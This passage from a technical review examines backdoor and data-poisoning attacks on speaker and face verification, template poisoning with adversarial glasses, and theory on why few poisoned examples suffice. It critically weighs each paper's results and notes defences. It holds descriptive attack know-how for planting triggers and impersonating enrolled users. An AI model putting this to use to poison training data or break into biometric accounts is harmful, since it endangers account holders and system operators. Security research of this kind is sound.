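An attacker could try to put the same trigger into recordings of every training speaker, so that it matches everyone. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, expected this to fail because of how such networks are trained. For a recording of speaker j, a common training loss is

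log Σ exp(S_k) − S_j

where S_k is the scaled similarity between the recording and the average of speaker k, and the sum runs over all speakers except j. Training lowers this loss by moving the recording towards its own speaker and away from everyone else. If recordings of speakers 1 and 2 both contain the same tone, training pulls the tone towards speaker 1 and away from speaker 2 in one case, and does the reverse in the other. The network may then fail to learn the trigger, or it may move all the speakers together and lose the ability to tell them apart.

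Zhai and colleagues instead used embeddings from a clean pre-trained network to sort the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices. They gave each cluster its own trigger, a quiet tone at a single frequency, and used a poisoning rate of 15%. The speakers in a cluster already have similar embeddings, so the network can more easily learn to place that cluster's tone near all of them. A stranger who enrols later will probably sound like some of the training speakers, so their template should fall near one of the clusters, and that cluster's tone may be similar enough to pass verification. The attacker doesn't know which cluster it will be, so he plays all 20 tones in turn.

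This attacker controls the training data but not the loss, the network or the enrolment. The tests used TIMIT, which has clear recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and noisier speech from 500 people in VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips. The attack targeted two types of network, d-vector and x-vector. The table gives the attack success rate, with the equal error rate in brackets.

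| Data and network | Clean model | Same tone for all speakers | One tone per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, d-vector | 2.5% (4.3%) | 0.0% (7.7%) | 63.5% (5.3%) |
| TIMIT, x-vector | 0.0% (3.1%) | 0.0% (4.0%) | 47.3% (4.0%) |
| VoxCeleb, d-vector | 4.0% (12.0%) | 99.5% (21.1%) | 52.0% (13.0%) |
| VoxCeleb, x-vector | 0.8% (11.3%) | 2.5% (19.7%) | 45.0% (15.7%) |

The single tone failed in both expected ways. It almost never passed verification in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it passed only because the network had become much worse at telling people apart.

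The cluster attack got into roughly half of the accounts, but an attack counted as successful if at least one of 20 tones passed. A system that locks an account after three failures would stop many of these attacks. Zhai and colleagues found that more clusters generally raised the success rate with little effect on ordinary errors, but each extra cluster adds an attempt. They describe the error rates as on par with those of the clean model, which is hard to accept for the x-vector network on VoxCeleb, where the rate rose from 11.3% to 15.7%. The TIMIT test set had only about 63 speakers, so the 63.5% success rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, even though each speaker was enrolled five times.

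### One face or voice that matches everyone

Some verification systems do have a target class. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes an attack on a Siamese network, which takes two photographs as input. Two identical branches turn the photographs into feature vectors, and the last layers use the differences between the vectors to estimate the probability that both show the same person. The network's two classes are "same person" and "different people", whoever the people are.

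The attacker can use the ordinary dirty-label method. He picks a small share of the training pairs, replaces one photograph in each with a picture of himself and labels the pair "same person", so that his own face becomes the trigger. Once the backdoor is in place, he can pass as any enrolled user, including someone who enrols later.

The training set had more than 20 million pairs, made from photographs of 8,077 people. The poisoned pairs used only ten pictures of the attacker, and each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They tested the network with new pictures of the attacker, taken with different cameras and in different poses, against 5,749 people who were not in the training data. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, the network accepted a single picture of the attacker as a match for 56% to 79% of these people. With 3% poisoned, the range was 85% to 98%, compared with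 less than 2% for a clean network. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 94.5% to 93.1% at worst.

The lowest success rates came from a picture taken from the side, while most of the ten poisoned pictures showed the face from the front. At 1%, using three different pictures one after another raised the success rate to about 85%.

Guo, Tondi and Barni assume that the attacker runs the training. They kept the standard loss but labelled the pairs themselves, which an outsider who contributes data could rarely do. A victim would normally collect photographs with names and have a program form the pairs. The program would label two pictures "same person" only if they carried the same name, so the attacker would have to get his face filed under a great many names. At a poisoning rate of 1%, more than 200,000 pairs contain his face.

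*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to voices. The attacker also controls both the data and the training of a d-vector network. The Inner variant replaces some recordings of other speakers with the attacker's own and leaves the loss unchanged. This causes the same conflict as a single tone, because training also pushes recordings with different labels apart. The Outer variant adds a term to the loss that rewards similarity between the attacker's recordings and the average voice of every speaker in the poisoned batches.

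Most of the attack's success came from the extra term. Outer succeeded on 88% to 92% of the enrolled speakers from TIMIT and 75% to 87% of those from VoxCeleb, depending on how the attacker chose his recordings. Inner succeeded on at most 36% of speakers from TIMIT and 22% from VoxCeleb. Outer's equal error rate stayed close to the clean model's on TIMIT and rose by about two points on VoxCeleb.

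Zhao and colleagues report success rates up to 35 percentage points higher than the cluster attack's, but the cluster attacker can't change the loss. Inner, which doesn't change the loss either, did worse than the cluster attack on both data sets. They tested Outer with the same ten recordings of the attacker that they had used in training, and counted a success if any of them passed, so the speaker-verification results don't show that the attacker could get in by speaking a new sentence. The face test did use new pictures.

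### MasterKey

In *MASTERKEY*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for a single trigger that would work without any control of the loss. When they repeated the experiment with one tone for everybody, the tone's embedding ended up next to one speaker's and far from most of the others. They therefore replaced the tone with an artificial voice whose embedding starts out fairly close to everyone's.

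To find this voice, the attacker uses a surrogate model to compute the average embedding c_j of each speaker j in a public collection. He then takes the embedding e that minimises

the average over j of ‖ e − c_j ‖

A speech generator produces a sentence in a voice with that embedding, and this recording is the trigger. Training doesn't have to move the recording's embedding as far to match each speaker, and the recording disturbs the speakers' own averages less. It also sounds like ordinary speech, whereas a listener could easily notice a pure tone.

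The experimenters added the trigger to up to 15% of each training speaker's audio and fine-tuned six pre-trained networks on the result. They then enrolled 310 people who were not in the training data, taken from TIMIT and LibriSpeech, another collection of recorded speech. They poisoned 53 models and attacked all 310 people in each, which makes 16,430 attacks on the same 310 voices. The table shows the results for two training losses with the trigger in 15% of the audio. TE2E compares a recording with a speaker's average, and the classification loss treats each training speaker as a class.

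| Network | Success on the clean model | Success, TE2E loss | Success, classification loss | Equal error rate: clean → TE2E; classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.8% → 5.7%; 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.4% → 8.5%; 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.4% → 8.7%; 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.8% → 6.8%; 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3% → 7.5%; 16.6% |
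| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.6% → 9.6%; 12.4% |

The abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but with the TE2E loss only D-Vector reached it. Two of the clean networks already accepted the trigger for more than half of the people, since it was designed to resemble everyone. On ECAPA, the backdoor raised the success rate by only 15 percentage points over the clean model's with one loss and 7 with the other, while ordinary errors roughly doubled.

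The amount of poison the attack needs also depends on the network. On D-Vector, the attack's success rate fell to zero when the trigger made up less than 9% of the audio, or when it was in the recordings of fewer than 75% of the speakers. ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger for about 40% of people at a poisoning rate of 1%, far more than without poison. VGG-M's acceptance rate never fell below 43%, but the clean VGG-M accepted the trigger more often than that, so this result doesn't show whether the backdoor works at low rates.

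The choice of threshold casts doubt on the high attack success rates. Guo, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the similarity exceeded 0.75, whereas the equal error rate is measured at the threshold where a model's false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. If poisoning pushes all voices closer together, that threshold can rise and the equal error rate can stay low, even though at 0.75 the model would accept almost any two voices as the same speaker.

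One of their experiments suggests that this happened. They enrolled 921 people from LibriSpeech and poisoned a model with data from 500 TIMIT speakers. The trigger passed for all 921, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. If many vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to one vector, their average similarity to each other must be at least about 0.92², or 0.85. The similarity between two strangers' templates would then typically exceed the threshold of 0.75. A bank would have to raise its threshold to keep using such a model, and the trigger might then no longer pass.

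The comparison with earlier attacks is also weak. MasterKey reports a success rate of 100% on LibriSpeech, compared with 52.0% for the cluster attack, which had an equal error rate of 13.0%. Both cluster attack figures are identical to those that Zhai and colleagues had published for VoxCeleb, a different dataset.

Most of the tests fed the trigger to the model as a digital file, which the paper calls an attack over the line. For the attack over the air, the experimenters played the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a phone up to a metre away. The success rate mostly stayed above 80% on the four models tested. For the attack by telephone, they played the trigger into one phone during a call and recorded it on another. To allow for the loss of sound quality, they had poisoned the training data with a version of the trigger that imitated a telephone line. Far fewer attacks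 worked without this step. The paper gives the success rate over the telephone as 80% in one sentence and as an average of over 60% shortly afterwards. The experimenters used the second phone in place of a bank's server and did not test any commercial system.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks on speaker verification are hard to find. *GDBack* (2026) attacks systems that identify speakers from a fixed list, and *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) attacks spoken keyword recognition. According to *STEP* (2026), which describes a detector for audio backdoors, most speech security systems use verification. But its main experiments are on classification, and its only verification test uses the cluster attack from 2020. For face verification, the 2025 study of complete systems by Le Roux and colleagues is an exception.

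Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report the exception for voices in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*. They first attacked speaker identification on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers, using false labels and a clicking sound as the trigger. With one target speaker, they poisoned 0.85% of the training data and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. With 20 targets and a different click for each, the average success rate was 75.4%.

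They then tried verification, but the cluster attack did not work on this larger data set. Next, they matched each click's target speaker with the enrolled person whose voice was most similar, hoping the click would also pass for that person. With the 20 targets from the identification attack, the success rate was mostly below 20%. The cosine similarities between the targets and their matches ranged from 0.33 to 0.73.

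In a test more favourable to the attacker, Fortier and colleagues compared 5,994 training speakers with 1,211 enrolled ones and chose the 20 most similar pairs. For several pairs with a similarity above 0.80, the click passed verification more than 90% of the time, but for others it still failed. Such close matches are rare, since most enrolled speakers had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70 to their closest match in the training set. An attacker also has to know who will enrol to find them. These experiments set the threshold from ordinary recordings, so they avoid the problem with MasterKey's fixed threshold.

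*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) calls backdoors an especially pronounced threat to speaker identification and verification. The results for clicks support this claim much more strongly for identification than for verification.

The attacks on verification ask for very different amounts of control:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Training loss | Attempts per victim | Success |
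|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tones (Zhai and colleagues) | Data | Unchanged | Up to 20 | 45–64% |
| Attacker's face (Guo, Tondi and Barni) | Data, pair labels and training | Unchanged | 1 | 56–79% at 1%; 85–98% at 3% |
| Attacker's voice, Inner (Zhao and colleagues) | Data and training | Unchanged | Up to 10 | 10–36% |
| Attacker's voice, Outer (Zhao and colleagues) | Data and training | Changed by the attacker | Up to 10 | 75–92% |
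| Artificial voice, MasterKey (Guo, Chen and colleagues) | Data | Unchanged | 1 | 71–100%, fixed threshold |
| Clicks (Fortier and colleagues) | Data | Unchanged | 1 | Mostly below 20%; above 90% for some near-doubles |

### Poisoning the template after deployment

A face's appearance changes with age, a beard or new glasses, so some verification systems update the user's template after enrolment. Whenever such a system accepts a new picture of the user, it adds the picture's embedding to the template. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) showed how an attacker could exploit these updates without modifying the network or its training data.

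The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can use the device several times. The system would reject his own face, so he wears glasses with a coloured pattern, computed to shift the embedding of his face part of the way towards the victim's. The system accepts the picture and stores it, which slightly widens the range of faces it will accept. He returns with glasses that disguise him less, and repeats this until the system accepts his face without glasses. From then on he needs no trigger, so this is a backdoor in a looser sense than the others. It also gives him access only to the victim's account.

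How quickly this works depends on how the system compares a new face with the stored ones. If it uses the average c of n stored embeddings, adding a new embedding x changes the average to

c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

If the system compares a new picture with the average of ten stored ones, the first poisoned picture moves that average only an eleventh of the way towards itself. If the system compares the new picture with the closest stored one instead, a single poisoned picture is enough to make it accept any picture similar to the poisoned one.

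Lovisotto and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims on three face recognition networks. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without the glasses. These results are for a white-box attacker and for systems that give old and new pictures equal weight:

| How the system compares faces | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
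|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the stored pictures | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

In the other configurations, which gave recent pictures more weight, the success rate after ten attempts was still at least 71%. The victim would hardly notice, because the system still accepted the victim's face about as often as before. In earlier work on template poisoning, the system discarded old pictures as it added new ones, and the victims were soon locked out.

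But the attacker needs to know the network. When he designed the glasses using a surrogate network, success after ten attempts dropped to around 15%, mostly because the system never accepted the disguised face. Even this attacker had tuned his choice of glasses by testing them on the target system with other people's templates. The experimenters also added the glasses to photographs digitally, so they didn't test whether a printed pair could place a face precisely enough between two people.

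The poisoned pictures all push the template in the same direction, towards the attacker. A check for consecutive updates in similar directions caught more than 99% of the attacks within the first two poisoned pictures. It also flagged about 7% of legitimate updates in most conditions, and up to 14% when users had put on glasses.

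## Theory: why the same attack works on different kinds of data

A classifier receives film reviews, molecules, Windows programs and faces as rows of numbers with labels. To lower the average loss, training gives more weight to any number that helps to predict the label, whether that number stands for a word, a bond between two atoms or the brightness of a pixel. An attacker can therefore attack any of these classifiers in the same way, by making some pattern predict a label in the training data.

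### A spam filter with two weights

A tiny spam filter shows the mechanism. It sees two numbers for each message. The first, x, sums up the ordinary evidence and is +1 if the words look legitimate and −1 if they look like spam. The second, z, is 1 if the message contains the trigger phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The filter computes the score

a·x + b·z

and calls the message legitimate if the score is positive. The clean training set has 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and none contains the phrase. With labels of +1 for legitimate mail and −1 for spam, training chooses the weights a and b that minimise

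Σ (score − label)² + 10·(a² + b²)

The second term, called regularisation, keeps the weights small, so the filter gives weight to a feature only if the data justify it. The attacker now adds m spam messages that contain the phrase and are labelled "legitimate".

| Poisoned messages (m) | Weight a | Weight b | Score of ordinary spam | Score of spam with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
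| 1 | 0.988 | 0.181 | −0.99 | −0.81 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.990 | −0.98 | +0.01 |
| 30 | 0.975 | 1.482 | −0.98 | +0.51 |
| 100 | 0.972 | 1.793 | −0.97 | +0.82 |

The filter classifies every clean message correctly in all five rows, because z is 0 in clean mail, so b has no effect. At the minimum, b = m(1 + a)/(m + 10). The backdoor works once b exceeds a, which happens when m is greater than 10a, or about ten messages.

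If the regularisation stays the same, the amount of clean mail hardly matters. About ten poisoned messages are still enough with 100,000 clean ones. If the trainer makes the regularisation 100 times stronger to match the larger data set, the attacker needs about 980 poisoned messages, the same share as before. Whether an attack needs a fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned messages can depend on a training setting, which may be one reason why experiments on different systems have disagreed.

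The attack is harder if the phrase also occurs in unpoisoned mail. If 40 correctly labelled spam messages contain it, the score of spam with the phrase is (m − 40)/(m + 40), ignoring regularisation, so the attacker needs more than 40 poisoned messages to outweigh them. Li and colleagues measured the same effect with common words in film reviews. The attack fails if the poisoned messages are correctly labelled, because legitimate messages that contain the phrase already score 0.99 without it, so b stays below 0.01.

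The calculation is the same whatever z stands for. It could record the presence of a subgraph, a set of feature values in a program or a pair of sunglasses. But the filter is given z as an input, whereas a deep network has to learn to compute such a feature from pixels or words. The last layer of a deep network usually adds up weighted features in the same way, so the calculation also applies there if the earlier layers produce a feature that responds to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found convolutional filters that responded to the trigger in their backdoored digit-recognition networks.

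### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) determined which two-class learning problems allow a backdoor. They assumed that at least one available model is always right and that the trainer picks a model with the fewest errors on the training set. A trigger may change an input in any permitted way that leaves its correct label unchanged.

Let H be the set of models that training can choose from, and h* the one that is always right. H can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every way of assigning labels b₁, …, b_k to those sets, some model h in H satisfies both

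h(x) = b_i for every x in X_i

h(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 for an ordinary input x

The memorization capacity is the largest such k, or the most extra rules a model can hold without making any mistakes on ordinary data.

A backdoor attacker can create sets of inputs by adding a permitted trigger to the inputs outside the target class. Manoj and Blum proved that an attack exists if the capacity for such sets is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors with different triggers at the same time.

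Their proof also gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, up to a constant factor:

( V + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the models are. It is the largest number of inputs to which the models can give every possible combination of labels. The size of the clean data set does not appear in the formula, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small if the clean set is large enough.

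The formula is not very useful for estimating how many poisoned texts an attack needs. A linear classifier for a dictionary of 10,000 words has a VC dimension of about 10,000, so for ε = 5% the formula gives about 200,000 poisoned texts times an unknown constant. In experiments, attacks on much more flexible models needed a few hundred or fewer.

Linear classifiers are vulnerable when the clean data leave some directions unused. If each input has d numbers but the clean data lie in a space of only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. A text classifier whose dictionary contains 300 words that never occur in the clean data can therefore learn at least 300 separate triggers. The dark corner in *BadNets* is another unused direction. Manoj and Blum also proved that a trigger in a random direction will probably work if d is large enough compared with s, so the attacker doesn't need to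 know what the clean data look like.

Linear classifiers become immune to backdoors when the data fill the space. For example, suppose the points are spread over a whole disc and the correct boundary is a straight line through the centre. Any other line through the centre puts a slice of the disc on the wrong side. Because clean points occur everywhere in the disc, the model would misclassify those in the slice, so the capacity is 0.

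"Immune" has a narrow meaning here, because an attack counts as successful only if some model fits every training example, clean and poisoned. A trainer who accepts a few errors may still get a tilted line that misclassifies some triggered points. The definition also requires that the backdoor not reduce accuracy on ordinary data, so inputs with the trigger must practically never occur there. This fits nonsense words and dark corners well, but not triggers such as the word "director" or the topic of artificial intelligence, which worked in experiments even though they appear in ordinary texts.

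More flexible models can have spare capacity even if the data fill the input space. In Manoj and Blum's example, a model divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into intervals with alternating labels. If it can switch labels more often than the task requires, it can memorise extra exceptions. But each exception has to be so small that ordinary data never land on it, such as a single point, and a practical trigger would have to move all inputs to such points.

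### How large a trigger has to be, and in which direction

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) calculates limits on a backdoored model's errors, where error means the average difference between the model's predicted probability and the ideal one. In its setting, the attacker adds a fixed shift, the trigger, to a share ρ of the training inputs and gives them the target label. The inputs can be raw data or embeddings from a network.

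Two quantities determine the limits. E is the model's error on a mixture of clean and poisoned data like the one it was trained on. It usually shrinks as the training set grows. The second quantity, q, measures how far the clean data spread in the direction of the trigger. It is the probability that a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the average of its class, measured in that direction, for whichever class has the higher probability. If error is a simple absolute difference and the trigger is long enough compared with the gap between the class averages in its direction, the bounds are

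error on clean inputs ≤ (E + q) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + q) / ρ

If E + q is 0.002 and the attacker poisons 5% of the data, the error is at most 0.0021 on clean inputs and 0.04 on triggered ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the limit on triggered inputs rises to 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The attack may still succeed at that rate, but the bound no longer guarantees it. Wang and colleagues left open the question of when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share of the data approaches zero.

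A longer trigger or a direction in which the clean data vary little makes q smaller. If each class follows a normal distribution, the best direction is the one with the smallest variance. The square of the trigger's length then has to grow in proportion to ln n, where n is the number of training examples. Success means doing about as well as a clean model, whose error falls as a power of n, so q has to fall as fast, and the tail of a normal distribution shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples doubles ln n, so the trigger needs to be only about 40% longer.

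If the clean data don't vary in some direction, q is 0 for a trigger of any length in that direction. Even an imperceptible shift is then sufficient if the model is flexible enough to use it. Such directions are the same unused space that makes linear classifiers vulnerable in Manoj and Blum's theory.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with these results but test them only weakly. In a simulation with 100 points in a plane, the attack worked best when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance. That direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class averages, so we can't tell from the simulation which property mattered. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, increasing a patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 out of 255 raised the attack's success rate from 87% to 99%.

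Results for other kinds of data look similar. Rare-word triggers needed less poisoned data than common-word triggers, and random subgraphs worked better as triggers than natural-looking ones. But inserting a word or rewiring a graph doesn't add the same shift to every input, so the bounds explain those results only by analogy.

A stronger trigger isn't always better if its strength differs between training and use. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the trigger at test time fixed and varied its strength α in the poisoned examples. They studied regularised linear models on two normally distributed classes, with roughly as many input dimensions as examples. With squared loss, the weight that the model learns for the trigger has the form

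A·α / (B + C·α²)

where A, B and C don't depend on α. The weight first rises with α and then falls towards zero.

The small spam filter behaves in the same way. If each of the 30 poisoned messages contains the phrase three times, so that z is 3, the weight b drops from 1.48 to 0.64, because a small weight multiplied by 3 is enough to fit the false labels. Spam that contains the phrase only once now scores −0.35, so the filter stops it. The weight a rises from 0.975 to 0.988, closer to its value without poison. Flynn and colleagues proved that clean performance tends to improve with α in this way, and also confirmed that the direction with the smallest variance is best for the attacker.

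They saw all three effects in ResNet-18, a deep image network, trained on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned. Chen and colleagues had also made the trigger fainter in poisoned face photographs than at test time, but they did so to hide it.

### One poisoned example

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question that Wang and colleagues left open. It proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data.

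The attacker still needs to know a good deal about the training. He has to know the number n of training examples, the length R of the longest clean input, the learning algorithm, the type of model, the strength of regularisation and the range of the model's outputs. He picks a random direction and makes one example that points in it, with the target label. For a linear classifier, the example's length r has to satisfy

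r > ½ · ( nτR + √( n²τ²R² + 4/C ) )

C sets the weight of the training data relative to regularisation. τ is a limit on how closely any clean input points in the same direction, measured by cosine similarity. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most inputs, so τ can be small.

The term nτR covers the worst case, in which all n clean examples counteract the poisoned one. With 1,000 clean examples and a τ of 0.1, the poisoned example has to be about 100 times as long as the longest clean input. If the attacker knows a direction that the clean data don't use, τ is 0 and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, however many clean examples there are. Peinemann and colleagues proved that in this case the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a model trained without the poison.

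To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to an input. The multiple is large enough to outweigh any score the original input could have.

The proof for neural networks needs more assumptions. The network must use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and have no biases, which are constants added in each layer. Its layers must be very wide, and training must leave the weights close to their random starting values. Without biases, doubling the network's input doubles its output. The attacker can therefore enlarge the trigger until the original input hardly affects the answer, but must know how sharply the network's output changes near the poisoned example.

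The experiments used seven data sets, including spam, phishing websites and photographs. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example was enough to control the model's answer on every test input that contained the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs fell only modestly, if at all. The poisoned examples were often much shorter than the proof requires, and on the spam data and CIFAR-10 they were no longer than the longest clean input.

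These experiments were done entirely in feature space. On CIFAR-10, the trigger at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image, and a real photograph probably couldn't reproduce that. A malware author or someone wearing glasses could scale up a trigger even less. Peinemann and colleagues also did not examine whether a defender would notice the poisoned example. Their result rules out a general guarantee that one poisoned example is harmless, but it doesn't show that one altered review or photograph would normally succeed.

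The proofs in these four papers cover different and mostly simple settings:

| Paper | Models and data in the proof | Poison | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoj and Blum | Two classes and a model that fits all the training data | A number that doesn't depend on the clean data | Puts inputs where clean data never occur |
| Wang and colleagues | Two classes whose data thin out away from the average | A fixed share | Long, or in a direction the clean data hardly use |
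| Flynn and colleagues | Regularised linear models and normally distributed classes | A fixed share | Moderate strength in training |
| Peinemann and colleagues | Regularised linear models; very wide ReLU networks without biases | One example | Long, and scalable at test time |

Manoj and Blum's theorem applies in principle to any set of models, including large neural networks, but they calculated the capacity only for simple ones. For BERT, a graph network or a speaker recogniser, the evidence that unused capacity lets the model learn a backdoor comes from experiments.

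### Triggers and natural features

If training treats a trigger like any other useful feature, a defender may be unable to tell the two apart. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no defender can do so without making assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

In one image-recognition experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the correct labels. The trained model then tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. A few cats with hats could plausibly appear in an unpoisoned data set. Other triggers work without any tampering during training. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to label a picture "deer".

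Two training sets can be identical, file by file, even though an attacker added the cats with hats to one and the photographer for the other happened to know many people who dress up their cats. A detection program that examines only the files has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

The argument applies only to a program that has only the data to work with. It does not cover a defender who also has trusted clean examples, knows where each file came from, or can check whether the labels are true. Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a theorem. The formal results in their paper concern a detection method that assumes the trigger is the strongest feature in the data.

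They define strength by counting. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. For classification, the output can be the margin by which the model prefers the label. The strength at k is

g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. This definition shows why a successful backdoor needn't look strong. In one test, Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and trained models on random halves of the data. The backdoor had already reached its full effect, so an additional poisoned example changed nothing and the measured strength was almost zero. When they trained on random samples of 30% instead, the strength became visible again. Filters that search for a link between a trigger and a label depend on similar assumptions.

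Research on shortcut learning also compares backdoors with correlations that occur naturally in data. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the builder wanted the model to use. A standard example is a model that should tell land birds from water birds but relies on the background, because most water birds in the training pictures are on water. Medical models have relied on marks that identify the hospital. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water, from those that arise from the way people collect the data. It places backdoors in the second group, as correlations that someone created on purpose.

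According to the survey, models tend to learn shortcuts because the training loss rewards correct answers however the model reaches them, and because shortcuts are often simpler than the intended features and can be less noisy. For example, a water bird may be half hidden or seen from behind, but the water around it is easy to recognise. A trigger is usually less noisy still, because the attacker can insert the same pattern every time. This fits the experiments in which attacks needed more poisoned data when the trigger varied, and those in which correctly labelled poison worked best in examples whose ordinary features were hard to recognise.

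The comparison is limited because a backdoor trigger appears in very few training examples, whereas the water in the bird pictures is a shortcut because it appears in most of them. A backdoored model also fails when the trigger is present, whereas the bird model fails when the water is missing or behind the wrong bird. A model that learns common shortcuts won't necessarily learn a rule from 50 examples among 100,000. Shortcut learning explains why training doesn't stop a model from using the trigger, but not why so few examples are enough. The linear example and the theorems explain that better.

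### Three learning algorithms on the same poisoned images

If backdoors come from lowering the training error, they shouldn't be limited to neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tests the *BadNets* attack on three older methods: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. The first two add up weighted pixels, as the small spam filter does with its two features. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees.

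The experimenters used 8,000 training images from each of two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the bottom right corner. For comparison, they trained the models on data where some images had random wrong labels and no trigger.

| Data and model | Attack success, 5% poisoned | Clean accuracy: before → after the attack | Clean accuracy with 20% random wrong labels |
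|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 98.6% | 90.1% → 90.1% | 83.0% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 99.6% | 84.0% → 83.3% | 79.1% |
| MNIST, random forest | 100% | 94.8% → 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 96.7% | 83.0% → 82.3% | 78.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 99.3% | 76.7% → 76.2% | 70.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 99.2% | 84.6% → 84.6% | 84.4% |

Robustness to random labelling errors does not protect a model against a backdoor. The random forest performed almost as well when a fifth of its labels were randomly wrong, yet it learned the backdoor almost perfectly from a quarter as many false labels. Random errors share no feature, so they largely cancel out when the trees vote. In the attack, every falsely labelled example contains the same white square, so each tree can reduce its training error by testing for that square.

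The results fit the theory, but the test was easy. Even the lowest poisoning rate meant 400 poisoned images with a bright patch in a corner that is normally dark, at least in the digit images. The attack already succeeded so often at that rate that raising it to 20% made little difference, so we can't tell from these results how success depends on the amount of poison. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed and did not report how often a clean model assigns triggered images to the target class. A harder test would use a task with no unused space, where a perfect attack should be impossible according to Manoj and Blum's theorem.

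The theorems also don't predict differences between models that can all learn the backdoor, such as the gaps between GIN and GraphSAGE on graphs or between LightGBM and the neural network on malware. Both models in each pair presumably had spare capacity, but they differed in how easily they learned the backdoor during training, which a capacity count doesn't measure.

### Verification

Verification fits these theorems poorly. All four assume a target class, which an attacker on speaker verification usually lacks.

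The unused space is also less useful to the attacker in biometric verification than in spam filtering. In a spam filter, the trigger has its own direction, so the filter can give it a large weight without changing the scores of clean mail. In verification, the trigger's embedding must be close to the targeted person's template. A single trigger that works against everyone therefore pulls the templates together, as one of the MasterKey experiments suggested. The more reliably the trigger passes, the harder it becomes for the system to tell people apart.

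The face verification attack by Guo, Tondi and Barni avoids this difficulty because their Siamese network is an ordinary classifier of pairs and can learn the rule without moving everyone's template. The theory suggests the attack should be strong, and it succeeded on most people.

Attacks on systems that compare embeddings were less consistent, even when attackers eased the geometric conflict by using a separate tone for each group of similar voices. This pattern fits the geometric argument, but the experiments also differed in their data, networks and thresholds, so they don't show that geometry caused it.

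## Tests of defences across kinds of data

The attack works with any pattern that predicts the target class in the training data. The defender has to find that pattern without knowing whether it is a word, a cluster of accounts or a pair of sunglasses, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the data alone can't show which patterns are malicious. Every defence therefore starts from an assumption about the trigger or the poisoned examples. An assumption that suits inserted words may fail for malware. Defences therefore carry over to other kinds of data less easily than the attack does, and most tests so far use text.

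### Triggers that favour one label

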